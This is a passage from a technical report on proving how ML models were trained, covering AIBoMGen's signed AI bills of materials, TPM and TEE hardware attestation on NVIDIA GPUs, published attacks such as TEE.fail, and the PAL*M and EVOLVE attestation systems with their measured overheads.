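A separate container regularly scans the workers' images for known vulnerabilities, and the AIBOM includes a summary of the findings. The scanner is Trivy. Attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing passwords through a compromised copy of Trivy, so it is safer to run the scanner in a different container from the training jobs.

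The platform creates an AIBOM for every job, and the engineer cannot switch this off. A verifier can then check the result through four endpoints, addresses on the gateway that each perform one task.

| What the verifier uploads | What the platform checks |
|---|---|
| The AIBOM | Its format and signature, and the link it refers to |
| The link | Its signatures, the layout and the artifact rules |
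| The link and one file | Whether the file's digest is the one in the link |
| The link, for a check of all files | Whether every listed file in the platform's storage still has its recorded digest |

Only the third check covers the hospital's own copy of a file, and the hospital would have to upload 14 GB of weights for the platform to compute digests that the hospital could compute itself in seconds or minutes. All four checks run on the platform's server, so a cautious verifier would use independent tools to check the digests and to verify the signatures with the platform's published key.

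The root of trust in this design is the locked-down platform. Its developers argue that a customer who could run arbitrary code during training could bypass or falsify the record. They rejected adding observation to ordinary notebooks and existing pipeline tools because some steps would go unobserved. They also decided against requiring TEEs from the start, though they plan to add them later.

In return, the record covers facts that Chains has to rely on the task to report. The platform's own program runs the passes over the data, so it can count them, and no customer script can download finished weights and present them as the result of training. The hospital could use such a record to answer its third question, whether the stated computation ran, as long as it trusts the operator.

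AIBoMGen severely limits what users can train and how. It supports only classification and regression models on tables and images, and only with the TensorFlow library. The firm could not use it for its summariser, which needs a language model and a custom `train.py`. For each new framework or script, the operator has to review the code and build it into the platform. This arrangement could work for a service that offers a few standard kinds of fine-tuning, where customers supply only data and settings, but a research group that changes its training code every day could not wait for the reviews.

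The developers also imagine a government consumer protection agency backing such a platform. This would help because a commercial operator earns its money from the firms whose runs it records, a problem the cryptography does not address.

### How long the record takes to make

The developers ran the whole system on one machine with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor, 32 GB of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. They trained with TensorFlow for 5 to 100 epochs (passes over the data) and timed training and AIBOM generation separately. The last column is calculated from their averages.

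| Epochs | Training | Making the AIBOM | AIBOM's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 s | 0.39 s | 2.9% |
| 10 | 23.9 s | 0.35 s | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 s | 0.39 s | 0.66% |
| 50 | 114.7 s | 0.38 s | 0.33% |
| 100 | 230.8 s | 0.38 s | 0.17% |

The share falls because training takes longer but making the AIBOM takes the same amount of work. Even in the shortest jobs, training time varied between runs by more than the time it took to make the AIBOM.

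These figures support the claim of negligible overhead only for small jobs. Training for more epochs rereads the same dataset and produces a model of the same size, so the worker has the same number of bytes to hash at the end. The test does not measure how the overhead grows with the size of the dataset or the model, which determines how long hashing takes. At the 1.15 GB per second that Sigstore's basic method reached, 0.38 seconds is enough to hash about 440 MB. If the measured time includes the hashing, the test files were probably smaller than that. The invented pipeline has 54 GB to hash, over a hundred times as much, and Sigstore's timings are a better guide to how long that would take.

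In a separate test, the developers varied the dataset and the model, but they measured file sizes, not time. The AIBOM grew slightly with the dataset and stayed small compared with both the dataset and the model.

### Attacks on the platform

The threat analysis in *AIBoMGen* groups possible attacks by target. It examines them by reasoning and does not report attempts to carry them out.

| Target | Main defences | What remains |
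|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Safe loading of models, format checks, isolated containers | Poisoned or biased data in a valid format |
| The training process | Read-only containers with few privileges, a compulsory AIBOM | Escape from the container, flaws in the gateway or worker code |
| Finished files | Digests, signatures, restricted storage | Theft of the signing key |
| User accounts | Login through Microsoft's Azure | Stolen logins, with no alerts for suspicious activity |

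The analysis leaves unknown software flaws and backdoors in the platform out of scope.

The first row contains the most direct threat to the ban on user code. A model definition looks like data, but in Keras, the part of TensorFlow that AIBoMGen uses for models, a file can include a Lambda layer with arbitrary code that runs when a program loads the model. An engineer could upload such a file and run code on the worker without logging in remotely. AIBoMGen turns on TensorFlow's safe loading mode to block this. Its developers add that someone should verify whether current versions of TensorFlow still let code through, and they suggest moving to a format such as Safetensors, which cannot hold code. AIBoMGen's guarantee depends on running no customer code, so this needs to be checked before anyone relies on the platform.

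If hostile code ran, it would start inside the container. An attacker who escaped the container would reach the worker, which also makes the link and signs the AIBOM. SLSA Level 3 addresses this risk by requiring the signing key to be kept away from the environment that runs the tenant's steps. A separate signing service would fit the platform's architecture. The developers propose stronger isolation such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which put an extra barrier between a container and the machine beneath it.

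AIBoMGen signs all customers' records with one key pair. A thief who copied the private key could forge a training record for any model. AIBoMGen does not yet use a transparency log, which would separate earlier records from later ones. Its developers plan to add Sigstore and Rekor, and recommend storing the key in a hardware security module, which signs on request without releasing the key.

They also suggest that in a production service each customer could control its own signing key and register the public half with the platform. That would limit the damage from the theft of one key, but it would undo much of the design, because a firm that holds the key for its own training records can sign a false record without using the platform. The self-signed script has the same weakness. Separate keys for customers are a good idea only if the platform keeps them or adds its own signature to each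 record.

The table doesn't cover a dishonest operator, who can change the training program, write to the storage and sign anything. The developers propose listing the digests of the worker and gateway code in each AIBOM, which would help the operator notice an intruder's changes. But an operator could still deceive the hospital by running altered code and listing the digests of the original.

The record also begins with the upload and ends with the trained model. The hospital would still need the data team's signed record to notice a shard that someone replaced before the upload, and a later evaluation would need a record from elsewhere. The platform does not link one AIBOM to another. If a publisher trained a base model on AIBoMGen and a firm then fine-tuned it there, both AIBOMs would list the base model's digest, once as an output and once as an input, but a verifier would have to find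 the first AIBOM and compare the digests by hand. The developers list automatic links between AIBOMs as future work.

Another item on that list could ease the ban on user code. The developers want training libraries such as TensorFlow to become "safe trainers", which would produce evidence of the training process and give outside tools a standard way to monitor it. They expect this to require fundamental changes to the libraries. Until then, an operator who wants to observe training closely has to control the training program.

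### Inventories made without watching the run

Most tools that generate an AIBOM don't observe training. ALOHA creates CycloneDX inventories for models on Hugging Face from metadata their publishers uploaded. *AIBoMGen* points out that ALOHA depends on this metadata reflecting the real training process, so it cannot detect a substituted model or preprocessing that the publisher left out. Relying on uploaded metadata also makes ALOHA far easier to use, because it can describe a model trained years ago, while AIBoMGen can describe only models trained on its own platform.

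*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, July 2026) presents a different kind of tool from AIBoMGen, one that produces SPDX 3.0 inventories from records a company already has. The tool takes settings and scores from the experiment tracker MLflow, dataset descriptions from Kaggle and model information from Hugging Face. For text fields such as intended use, it uses a language model to summarise the training code and documentation on GitHub. If the preferred source for a field returns nothing, AIGen tries the next one. If required fields are still missing, it continues and logs them for a person to fill in later. The paper's introduction also credits AIGen with signed attestations, but cites AIBoMGen for them.

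Its developers tried it on eight open-source projects, after modifying the training scripts to use MLflow. They rated 59 per cent of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and another 32 per cent as good, with little missing. Fields copied from MLflow and Kaggle got the best ratings. The language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that ran locally, sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. It also had trouble describing a model's limitations, which often requires knowledge that is not in the code.

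This would be a real improvement for a firm that has documented very little. But the ratings measure how well the inventory reflects its sources, and MLflow's entries come from the training script. If the script logs three epochs but stops after one, AIGen will copy the wrong number into the inventory, and the field will appear correct.

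## How hardware vouches for a computation

The operator of a training platform can change the training program, log in to a run and sign whatever it likes. Hardware attestation is meant to take that power away by keeping the signing key inside a chip, where the operator's staff cannot read it. The chip signs only a description of the software it has measured. The hospital then has to trust the chip maker and several others instead of the administrators.

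### Measured boot

The older method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that most servers contain. When a server starts, it runs a chain of programs, such as the firmware, the boot loader and the operating system's kernel. Each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the digest, known as a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM keeps a running value in a register. Software cannot write to this register directly and can only ask the TPM to update it:

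```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end before hashing them. We can replace H with the toy hash function from the log example, which computes 3L + 7R and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the three programs have the measurements 41, 27 and 68.

| Program | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3 × 0 + 7 × 41 = 287 | 87 |
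| Boot loader | 3 × 87 + 7 × 27 = 450 | 50 |
| Kernel | 3 × 50 + 7 × 68 = 626 | 26 |

Swapping the last two measurements would take the register from 87 to 37 and then to 0, so its final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as the programs.

Suppose someone installs a tampered boot loader with the measurement 28. The genuine firmware hashes the boot loader before running it, so the register already holds 57 when the tampered code starts. If that code then reports the genuine kernel, the register moves to 47. To hide the change, the code would have to send one more measurement that turns 47 into 26. With the toy function, 55 would work, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for SHA-256. Restarting the server resets the register, but then the firmware measures the boot loader again.

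A verifier sends the TPM a nonce, a random number chosen for this one request, and the TPM signs the nonce together with the register's value. The nonce stops anyone from replaying an old answer. The server also supplies its list of measurements, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that the list produces the signed value. No earlier program measures the first program in the chain, so the verifier has to trust it.

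A TPM records which software started, but it does not protect a program once it is running. The platform operator could boot approved software and then alter the training program in memory without changing the value in the TPM's register.

### Isolation and the hardware quote

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the running program as well. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). On servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The operator still starts the virtual machine and can switch it off at any time.

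The signed report is a hardware quote. For the train step, it would contain the following.

| Part of the quote | What it tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Which software the processor loaded into the virtual machine |
| Security version | Whether the chip's firmware includes the fixes for known flaws |
| Nonce | That the chip made the quote after someone chose this number |
| The program's own data | Whatever short value the program supplied |
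| Signature and certificates | That the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, according to its maker |

Intel and AMD provide one 64-byte field for the nonce and the program's data, so a program usually hashes the two together.

The measurement covers the software at launch, but not the 400 shards that the program reads later or the model it produces. The program has to hash those itself. It can write the train statement, with all its digests, and request a quote with this in the data field:

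```
data = SHA-256(nonce || SHA-256(train statement))
```

The chip certifies only that software with the stated measurement supplied this value, and does not check whether the value is correct. If the measured program hashes each shard as it reads it and writes the statement itself, the hospital has good reason to believe the digests. But if the measured image lets an administrator log in, or lets `train.py` write to the statement, someone could supply false digests and the quote would still be valid.

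Alternatively, the program can generate a key pair when it starts and put the public key's digest in the data field. It then signs ordinary in-toto statements with the private key, which exists only in the protected memory. One quote covers every checkpoint and the final model, and the hospital's existing tools can check the signatures. But anyone who extracted the private key could sign false statements that appeared to come from this run.

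Software that controls access to models uses the same kind of binding. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a system from OPAQUE that keeps a model encrypted until the customer's machine proves what it is running. The machine requests a single-use challenge, and its quote ties that challenge to the measurement and to a fresh key for receiving the model's decryption key. A separate service checks this evidence, then encrypts the decryption key so that only this launch can read it. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but the suite uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so the result confirms the program's logic but not the hardware.

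Unlike OPAQUE's service, the hospital may be unable to send a nonce to the run, because it may receive the model months after training. The firm could instead choose the nonce at launch, or the program could use the latest root of a public log such as Rekor, since nobody could have known that root earlier. A nonce chosen by the platform operator would not establish when the run took place.

### What the verifier has to check

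Before relying on a quote, the hospital needs to check that:

1. the certificates lead to the chip maker's root certificate, using a copy the hospital obtained separately;
2. the maker has not revoked any of the certificates;
3. the signature fits the key in the last certificate;
4. the nonce is the expected one;
5. the security version is recent enough and the virtual machine was not in debugging mode, which would let the host look inside;
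6. the measurement equals a reference value for approved software;
7. the data field matches the statement or signing key that came with the model.

Standard tools can do most of this. The reference value takes more work because it needs a trustworthy source. If the platform operator publishes a digest and says it belongs to an honest training program, the hospital still has to trust the operator.

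Reproducing the value is safer, and it is far easier than training a model a second time. The operator publishes the source code and a build recipe that fixes the version of every component. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, builds the virtual machine's image and calculates the measurement the processor should report. This build must match the operator's bit for bit, so the recipe must also fix details such as timestamps and the order of files. The operator may also have to disclose the virtual firmware and the number of virtual processors, since these can affect the measurement.

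A match identifies the program but does not show that it is trustworthy, so someone still has to read the source code. Nobody outside NVIDIA can read all of it, because most of the components for NVIDIA's confidential computing are closed-source, including parts of the CUDA software that training programs use to run work on GPUs (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). An auditor can confirm that the image contains NVIDIA's published files but cannot check what every part of them does.

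### Extending the protection to a GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects the processor and its memory, but most of the training happens on GPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but they have to work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret key with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so different firmware gives a different signing key. A chain of five certificates connects the signing key to NVIDIA's root.

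A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the chain. It uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the driver's, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the GPU's report, which has 64 records of firmware and settings, and compares them with reference values from another NVIDIA service. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

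This report describes the GPU, not the training script. The hospital therefore relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to check the GPU before training and include the result in the evidence that the processor's quote covers.

Data then travels between the processor and the GPU over a connection that the operator could watch or alter, so the driver and the GPU agree on session keys. The sender encrypts or signs the data and places it in shared, unprotected memory, and the receiver fetches and checks it. A firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the registers from the host, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned nonzero values. They asked NVIDIA what those registers do and why they must stay visible.

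Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protected path. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some information about their position in the queue was not. A hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the researchers describe as a partial loss of integrity. For a training record this is more serious than a leak, because the hospital needs to know that the computation ran as described. The researchers could only infer how CUDA protects datasets and weights in transit, because that code is closed.

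Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell introduced memory encryption, whereas *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that a firewall protects the memory without encryption. Yin and Wang rely partly on Gu and colleagues, who tested an older chip, so the question remains open. The answer matters only if an attacker can probe memory inside the GPU's package, which Gu and colleagues consider very difficult.

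### Several GPUs and several machines

The invented train step uses eight GPUs, which exchange results constantly over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The protection of that traffic depends on the generation.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, ordinary confidential mode | 1 GPU | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
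| B200 or B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Within one security domain, according to NVIDIA |

NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption in Protected PCIe mode to improve performance. This mode gives the whole group of GPUs to one customer, and the attestation covers the switches as well.

Customers on a B300 system can share its switches, with each customer using a group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The operator controls the host software that sets up these groups. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can verify its virtual machine and its GPUs, but not this software or the routing tables that determine where the GPU traffic goes. They ran two groups of two GPUs at the same time, and each virtual machine detected only its own GPUs. A software fault prevented them from testing a computation on all eight GPUs.

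Larger runs span several machines, each with its own confidential virtual machine and its own quote. The hospital must verify every quote and establish that these machines worked together and with no others. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Vera Rubin would simplify this by treating a whole rack as one unit. NVIDIA describes the system as in full production, but the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a June talk by NVIDIA that still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

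*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that in 2025 only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode for production use. No cloud provider offered that mode on Blackwell's B100, although the chip supports it.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA says inference in confidential mode runs at up to 98 per cent of its normal speed. Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid timed training steps on eight B200 GPUs with Intel TDX, with the protection switched on and off on the same machine.

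| Training job | Unprotected step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting the traffic between GPUs. The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and Yin and Wang found the same on a B300, where large matrix multiplications reached 99.8 per cent of normal speed. If the invented train step moved to B200s and slowed by 11 to 13 per cent, its 18 hours and 41 minutes would grow by a little over two hours, compared with the 47 seconds needed to hash the dataset and model.

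Transfers from the processor to the GPU slow down much more, from 55 to 11 GB per second in Yin and Wang's measurements. This hardly affects the train step, because reading the 40 GB dataset three times would take about 11 seconds instead of two. It matters more when a program frequently moves data in small pieces. In Yin and Wang's tests of models answering queries, throughput fell by 13 to 27 per cent, and changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss in one common case. With software tuned for confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid cut the loss to between 1 and 3 per cent.

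Both pairs work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala Network, so they are independent of NVIDIA but have a commercial interest in the results. Yin and Wang's B300 results mostly come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or virtual machine start-up, though these should add little to a run of many hours.

Earlier, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported much worse figures in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. The B200 measurements are a better guide, because the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software, as NVIDIA had not yet released the drivers for several GPUs. They checked this imitation against a real H100, but with only one GPU, so the check did not cover traffic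 between GPUs.

Their analysis still explains where the slowdown comes from. In the most common method, *n* GPUs combine their results by passing pieces around a ring in 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at each step every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If the GPUs do this *k* times per batch of data, each performs 4*k*(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations. GPT-2 XL combined results 142 times per batch, so each of four GPUs performed 1,704 operations. Sending fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

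It is not known how much confidential mode slows training across several machines. According to Asad and Grunseid, it blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network, so data has to go through both processors. Neither they nor Yin and Wang measured the effect. A newer standard called TDISP would let a processor admit a GPU or network card directly into its protected area, but the systems they tested did not support it.

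### Who the hospital still has to trust

If the hospital accepts a quote for the train step, it no longer has to trust the platform's administrators or the host software they control, but it still has to trust other parties.

| Trusted party | How a false record could pass |
|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Their chips have a flaw, or they certify a key that is not in a genuine chip |
| Their certificate and revocation services | The service reports a stolen key as valid |
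| Their update services | A signed firmware update makes the chip report falsely |
| The authors of the measured software | A bug lets the training script change the statement |
| Whoever supplies the reference values | The list of approved software includes a dishonest program |
| Whoever has physical access to the servers | Someone attacks the hardware and extracts a key |

With B300s the hospital also depends on the host software that controls the switches. If the platform operator writes the training program, supplies the reference value and runs the data centre, it appears in three of these rows, and the hospital has gained much less than the word "hardware" suggests. The hospital can check the program by reading its source code and the reference value by reproducing the measurement, but the operator's physical access to the machines is harder to guard against.

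### TEE.fail and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the server chips that confidential GPUs depend on. They placed a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory to observe the traffic. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its host software, and a platform operator has both. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000.

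| Hardware | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, 5th generation, with TDX and SGX | The key that certifies the machine's quotes | Signing false quotes for any software |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 5, with SEV-SNP | Signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine | Signing as that program |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | The use of a genuine GPU report from another computer | Passing the GPU check while running work without protection |

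The Intel machine had every available update, and Intel's service rated it fully trustworthy. The AMD result directly threatens the design in which a training program signs its statements with a key held in protected memory, because an attacker could steal that key while the chip's quote remained genuine.

The researchers blame a change Intel made to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The newer encryption turns the same data into the same scrambled text each time, and patterns in that text revealed the keys. They also say that server chips dropped earlier protections against tampering with memory and replaying its old contents, so the second of Asad and Grunseid's three properties may not hold against someone with physical access.

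The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail weeks after two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared on servers with older DDR4 memory.

AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. SC Media reported that Intel did not plan to issue one either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that an update could not change the memory encryption in its current processors.

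AMD's position is consistent with its documentation but doesn't fit how many people use these chips. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors design server TEEs for data centres whose operator keeps the machines physically secure, while customers often buy them to avoid having to trust the operator. The hospital is in the same situation. A quote protects it well against a dishonest administrator working remotely, but considerably less against an operator willing to open its own servers.

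### What a stolen attestation key does

A valid signature on a quote does not show that the key was still inside the chip. If the platform operator extracted the key from one of its Intel servers, it could train the model on ordinary GPUs for one pass instead of three and write a statement claiming three. The operator could then use the key to sign a quote containing the approved measurement, the latest security version, the firm's nonce and the digest of the false statement. All seven of the hospital's checks would succeed. Reproducing the reference measurement would not help, because the operator can copy the correct value into the quote without running the software.

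The chip maker can revoke the stolen key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject every quote signed with that key, whether genuine or forged. But somebody first has to discover the theft, and an operator that stole a key from its own machine has no reason to report it. The operator could also extract a key from another server of the same model.

As with any signing key, if the chip's key is stolen, the hospital can still rely on quotes recorded in a public log before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, every quote from the chip is in doubt.

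Revocation works better after a flaw in software or firmware than after an attack like TEE.fail. Gu and colleagues cite many such flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, which the makers had to fix with updates. A chip that derives its signing key partly from its firmware version gets a new key after the update, and the verifier can refuse quotes with an older security version. TEE.fail exploits the memory encryption itself, so a new key on the same chip would be open to the same attack.

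Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where a chip is before trusting it. A verifier could accept only processors in known cloud data centres, or only individual chips on an approved list, and several blockchain projects have begun to do this. For the train step, the firm could require a machine whose chip identity a large cloud provider has confirmed. This would exclude quotes signed with a key from a server outside the list. The hospital would still have to trust the provider to stop its staff from attaching equipment to the servers.

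## Systems that attest training with hardware

A quote can include only 64 bytes chosen by the program, enough for two SHA-256 digests. The designer of a training record must therefore decide which facts those digests cover and which program collects them. Some systems cover one fine-tuning run, while others cover a single model answer or a whole chain of steps.

The main alternative to hardware attestation is a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a verifier by mathematics alone that a computation ran as claimed, without revealing the data. But *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of more than 1,000 times relative to training, even for a model with only 10 million parameters.

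### A fixed container and a property card

AICert, from Mithril Security, is among the simpler designs. It uses a TPM's boot measurements to bind a fixed fine-tuning container to the digests of the dataset and the output weights. In the invented pipeline, the hospital could check from the boot measurements that the platform had started the approved container, and from the digests which shards went in and which weights came out. Because the container is fixed, the hospital has to review it only once, but the firm cannot use its own `train.py`, a restriction much like AIBoMGen's ban on user code.

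A TPM's weakness is that, unlike a TEE, it does not protect the running container. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on TEE-based records of how a model was trained.

Laminator, a research system from 2024, uses Intel SGX, a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The protected program trains or tests a model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and obtains a quote that covers the hashes. The result is a property card, which is a model card or datasheet with hardware evidence for its entries. If the evaluator's report were a property card, the hospital would know that an identified program had computed the score from this model and these test cases.

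*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains why Laminator cannot handle a language model. Laminator has to do all its work inside an SGX program on the main processor, but the clinical summariser needs GPUs, and a large training set may not fit in protected memory. Laminator's designers used it only for classifiers.

### Property attestations for large models

PAL\*M, which shares three of its designers with Laminator, runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. It treats a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning, the relationship is:

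```
new model = FineTune(old model, tokeniser, settings, dataset)
```

The tokeniser turns text into the numbers a model reads. PAL\*M hashes every item in this line and obtains the GPU's report on its own firmware and configuration. It combines the digests with the name of the operation and a challenge, and passes the result to the processor for the quote. The hospital doesn't have to see the clinical notes, but it needs a trustworthy reference digest for them, such as one signed by the data team.

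The system has similar definitions for preprocessing, training from scratch, evaluation, answering questions and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). A verifier can link the resulting records by comparing digests. If the firm retrained the summariser after the evaluation, the model digest in the evaluation record would not match the one in the latest fine-tuning record.

For training, when the verifier is usually absent, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp. For inference, they prefer random numbers that the verifier publishes with expiry times, because a model provider could otherwise run a query many times and keep the most favourable answer.

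### A hash for data read in random order

Training programs often leave a large dataset on disk and fetch records in random order. The disk is outside the protected memory, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program fetches it, which leaves no delay between hashing and use. Like the dataset check in *Sentry*, it needs a result that does not depend on the order of the records, and it gets one from an incremental multiset hash:

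```
total = product of H(record || index), modulo a large prime
```

The index is the position the program requested. Suppose the dataset has three notes in positions 0, 1 and 2, the prime is only 101, and a toy hash function gives the correctly numbered notes the values 12, 45 and 83. After each multiplication, the program divides by 101 and keeps only the remainder.

| What the disk returns | Product | Remainder |
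|---|---|---|
| The right notes, in the order 0, 1, 2 | 12 × 45 × 83 | 77 |
| The right notes, in the order 2, 0, 1 | 83 × 12 × 45 | 77 |
| A falsified note for position 1 | 12 × 46 × 83 | 63 |
| Notes 0 and 1 exchanged | 20 × 71 × 83 | 94 |
| Note 0 for both position 0 and position 1 | 12 × 71 × 83 | 16 |

In the fourth row, the program requests position 0 but receives note 1, so it hashes that note with the wrong position and gets 20 instead of 45. It also hashes note 0 with the wrong position and gets 71. If the hashes didn't include the position, the swap would leave the remainder at 77. With a prime this small, anyone could find a false set of notes that also gives 77, but PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

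As in *Sentry*, this method exposes a falsified note only after the model has been trained on it, and the total does not show which note was falsified. The total also does not show the order in which the program read the data, so the verifier has to rely on the measured program and its random seed for that.

PAL\*M requires the program to read every record exactly once. The invented run makes three passes, so it would need a separate total for each. If a program reads only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree instead.

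The data team signs SHA-256 digests, which a verifier cannot compare with a multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore has an operation that reads the dataset, computes both kinds of digest and attests that they came from the same data. This operation took 337.5 seconds on a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of books. The firm would have to run it only once per dataset version.

### What the measurements cost

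Chantasantitam and colleagues ran PAL\*M with one H100, 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. They reported an overhead below 11 per cent for common operations, calculated as the extra time divided by the total time with PAL\*M. The last column in this table shows the extra time divided by the time without PAL\*M, the usual measure of slowdown. In every case with a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

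| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Session of 50 questions to Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

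The multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the operation. That hardly mattered when fine-tuning Llama, where the GPU spent 311 milliseconds on each record, but it dominates the running time when a program only computes statistics. An alternative hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47 per cent. The tested version's running time varies with its input, which could leak information, so it was judged suitable only for public data.

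The low figure for fine-tuning might not apply to the invented train step. If the dataset held 10 million notes, eight GPUs making three passes in 18 hours and 41 minutes would process a note every 2.2 milliseconds. Hashing the notes one at a time would take about 20 hours, longer than the training. Eight processes in parallel could cut this to two and a half hours.

The firm could more easily have PAL\*M load all the shards into protected memory and hash them once with SHA-256, because 40 GB would fit in the memory of a virtual machine like the one in the experiments. With this method, hashing and attestation added about 0.01 per cent to GPT-2's training time. The multiset hash is more useful for collections such as the Pile, which contains over 800 GB of text.

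All these figures compare PAL\*M with a machine already running in confidential mode, so they exclude the overhead of that mode. The model also has to fit in the GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work.

They checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Tamarin found no way for a dishonest host to forge a record. But the model treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit, and the threat analysis excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which are unintended clues, such as timing or power use, from which an attacker can infer a secret.

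### Recording one operation inside a virtual machine

PAL\*M's quote identifies the program that the processor loaded, but that program may have bugs. An attacker who exploited a bug in PyTorch, for example, could replace the model's weights after PAL\*M had hashed them, and the quote would look the same. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, which monitors the program while it runs and produces a record for each operation.

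It does this in four stages:

1. A tool modifies the program during compilation. Most writes to memory, and every call whose destination is decided only at run time, now have to go through a monitor.
2. The monitor starts as part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the processor measures it. The program cannot write to the memory that holds the monitor's data.
3. When a user requests an operation, the monitor stores the input and gives only that operation permission to write the output.
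4. When the operation ends, the monitor puts the input, the output and four flags into the quote's data field. The flags show whether the operation started and finished, and whether the monitor detected any forbidden writes or calls.

Suppose a service runs a large summariser and a small one in the same virtual machine, and the hospital requests the large one. If the small model's code tries to write the answer, the monitor blocks the write and sets a flag to zero, and the verifier then rejects the record. However, if an attacker exploited a bug in the large model's code to make it write a wrong answer, that write would break none of the rules.

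The prototype runs on Intel TDX with four virtual processors and no GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on groups of decision trees and small neural networks, the largest of which was 29 MB.

| | Decision trees | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per request, relative to no monitoring | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |

Each monitored write adds about half a microsecond, so the slowdown was worst for networks that did little arithmetic between writes, reaching 3.73 times in one case. The largest absolute delay was still under two milliseconds. Formal proofs cover the functions that decide whether to allow a write or call, but not the rest of the monitor.

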